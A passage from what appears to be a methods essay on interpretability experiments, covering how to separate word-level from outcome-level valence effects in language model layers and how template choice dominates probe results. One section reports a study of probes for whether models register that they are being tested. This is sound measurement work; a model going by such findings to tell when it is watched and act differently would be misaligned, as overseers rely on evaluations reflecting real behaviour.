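The same sentences can test the two explanations that Venkatesh left open for the early effect of bad news. The effect should appear with the word "rejected" if the first explanation is right, and with the bad outcome if the second is right.

| Sentence | Outcome | Depth if negative words are distinctive | Depth if bad news comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My complaint against them was accepted" | Good | Late | Late |
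| "My complaint against them was rejected" | Bad | Early | Early |
| "Their complaint against me was accepted" | Bad | Late | Early |
| "Their complaint against me was rejected" | Good | Early | Late |

Sentences like the PhD pair cover only the top two rows, where the predictions agree. With sentences for all four rows, the researcher can regress the depth of the effect on c and o. A clear coefficient for c would support lexical distinctiveness, and one for o would support a real difference between good and bad news, though both could contribute. If neither coefficient differs from zero in matched sentences, text length or the choice of baseline becomes a more likely cause of the original result.

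The distinctiveness explanation also predicts that, among negative verbs, those with higher log-odds of bad news in ordinary text should act earlier. If the verbs act at different depths but not in that order, something other than distinctiveness probably explains the difference.

The researcher should compare good and bad outcomes only from the layer where information about whose complaint it is reaches the patched token, since any earlier effect is lexical. The researcher should also use the average depth of the effect, weighted by its size, rather than the peak layer, which can be very unstable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) resampled the test items behind a published set of peak layers for a different kind of probe. The peak typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%.

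### Verbs, nouns and templates as samples

A thousand sentences built from "accepted" and "rejected" contain only two verbs, so they are weak evidence about other verbs. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers for generalising to a language from a handful of words as if those words were all of it, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose b(outcome) varies between verb pairs with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error from this variation is 0.42 with two pairs and 0.15 with 16, however many sentences the researcher writes.

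The analysis should therefore let b(word) and b(outcome) vary by verb pair, noun and sentence template, and estimate the average and spread of each. A mixed-effects regression does this. Held-out tests should leave out whole verbs, nouns and templates in turn, as well as particular pairs.

The choice of templates may matter most. In August 2026, Noël studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six templates that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs of prompts with identical task text. In each of ten models, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction from every pair and scored it by how well it separated 400 other texts.

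Two directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. The wording of the prompts also determined whether larger models appeared to score higher or lower. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

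Correlations over four models are fragile, but the trend was also both positive and negative in two other model families, with six and four sizes. Noël also found that a bag-of-words classifier could separate the 400 texts with an AUROC of 0.993, so even a direction with no information about testing could score well. The prompts were short paragraphs of instructions, which leave more room for variation than a seven-word sentence about a complaint. Valence directions may therefore depend less on the template, but a study with one template couldn't test this.

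More test items would hardly have helped. On a scale where 1 means perfectly reliable differences between models, a single pair of prompts scored 0.018. Unlimited items would have raised this only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine pairs of prompts, assuming models differ as much as earlier studies reported. This estimate is for ranking models, so it doesn't directly apply to comparing word and outcome effects within one model. A valence study could estimate how many templates it needs by computing both directions separately in each of about ten templates and checking how closely each direction agrees across them.
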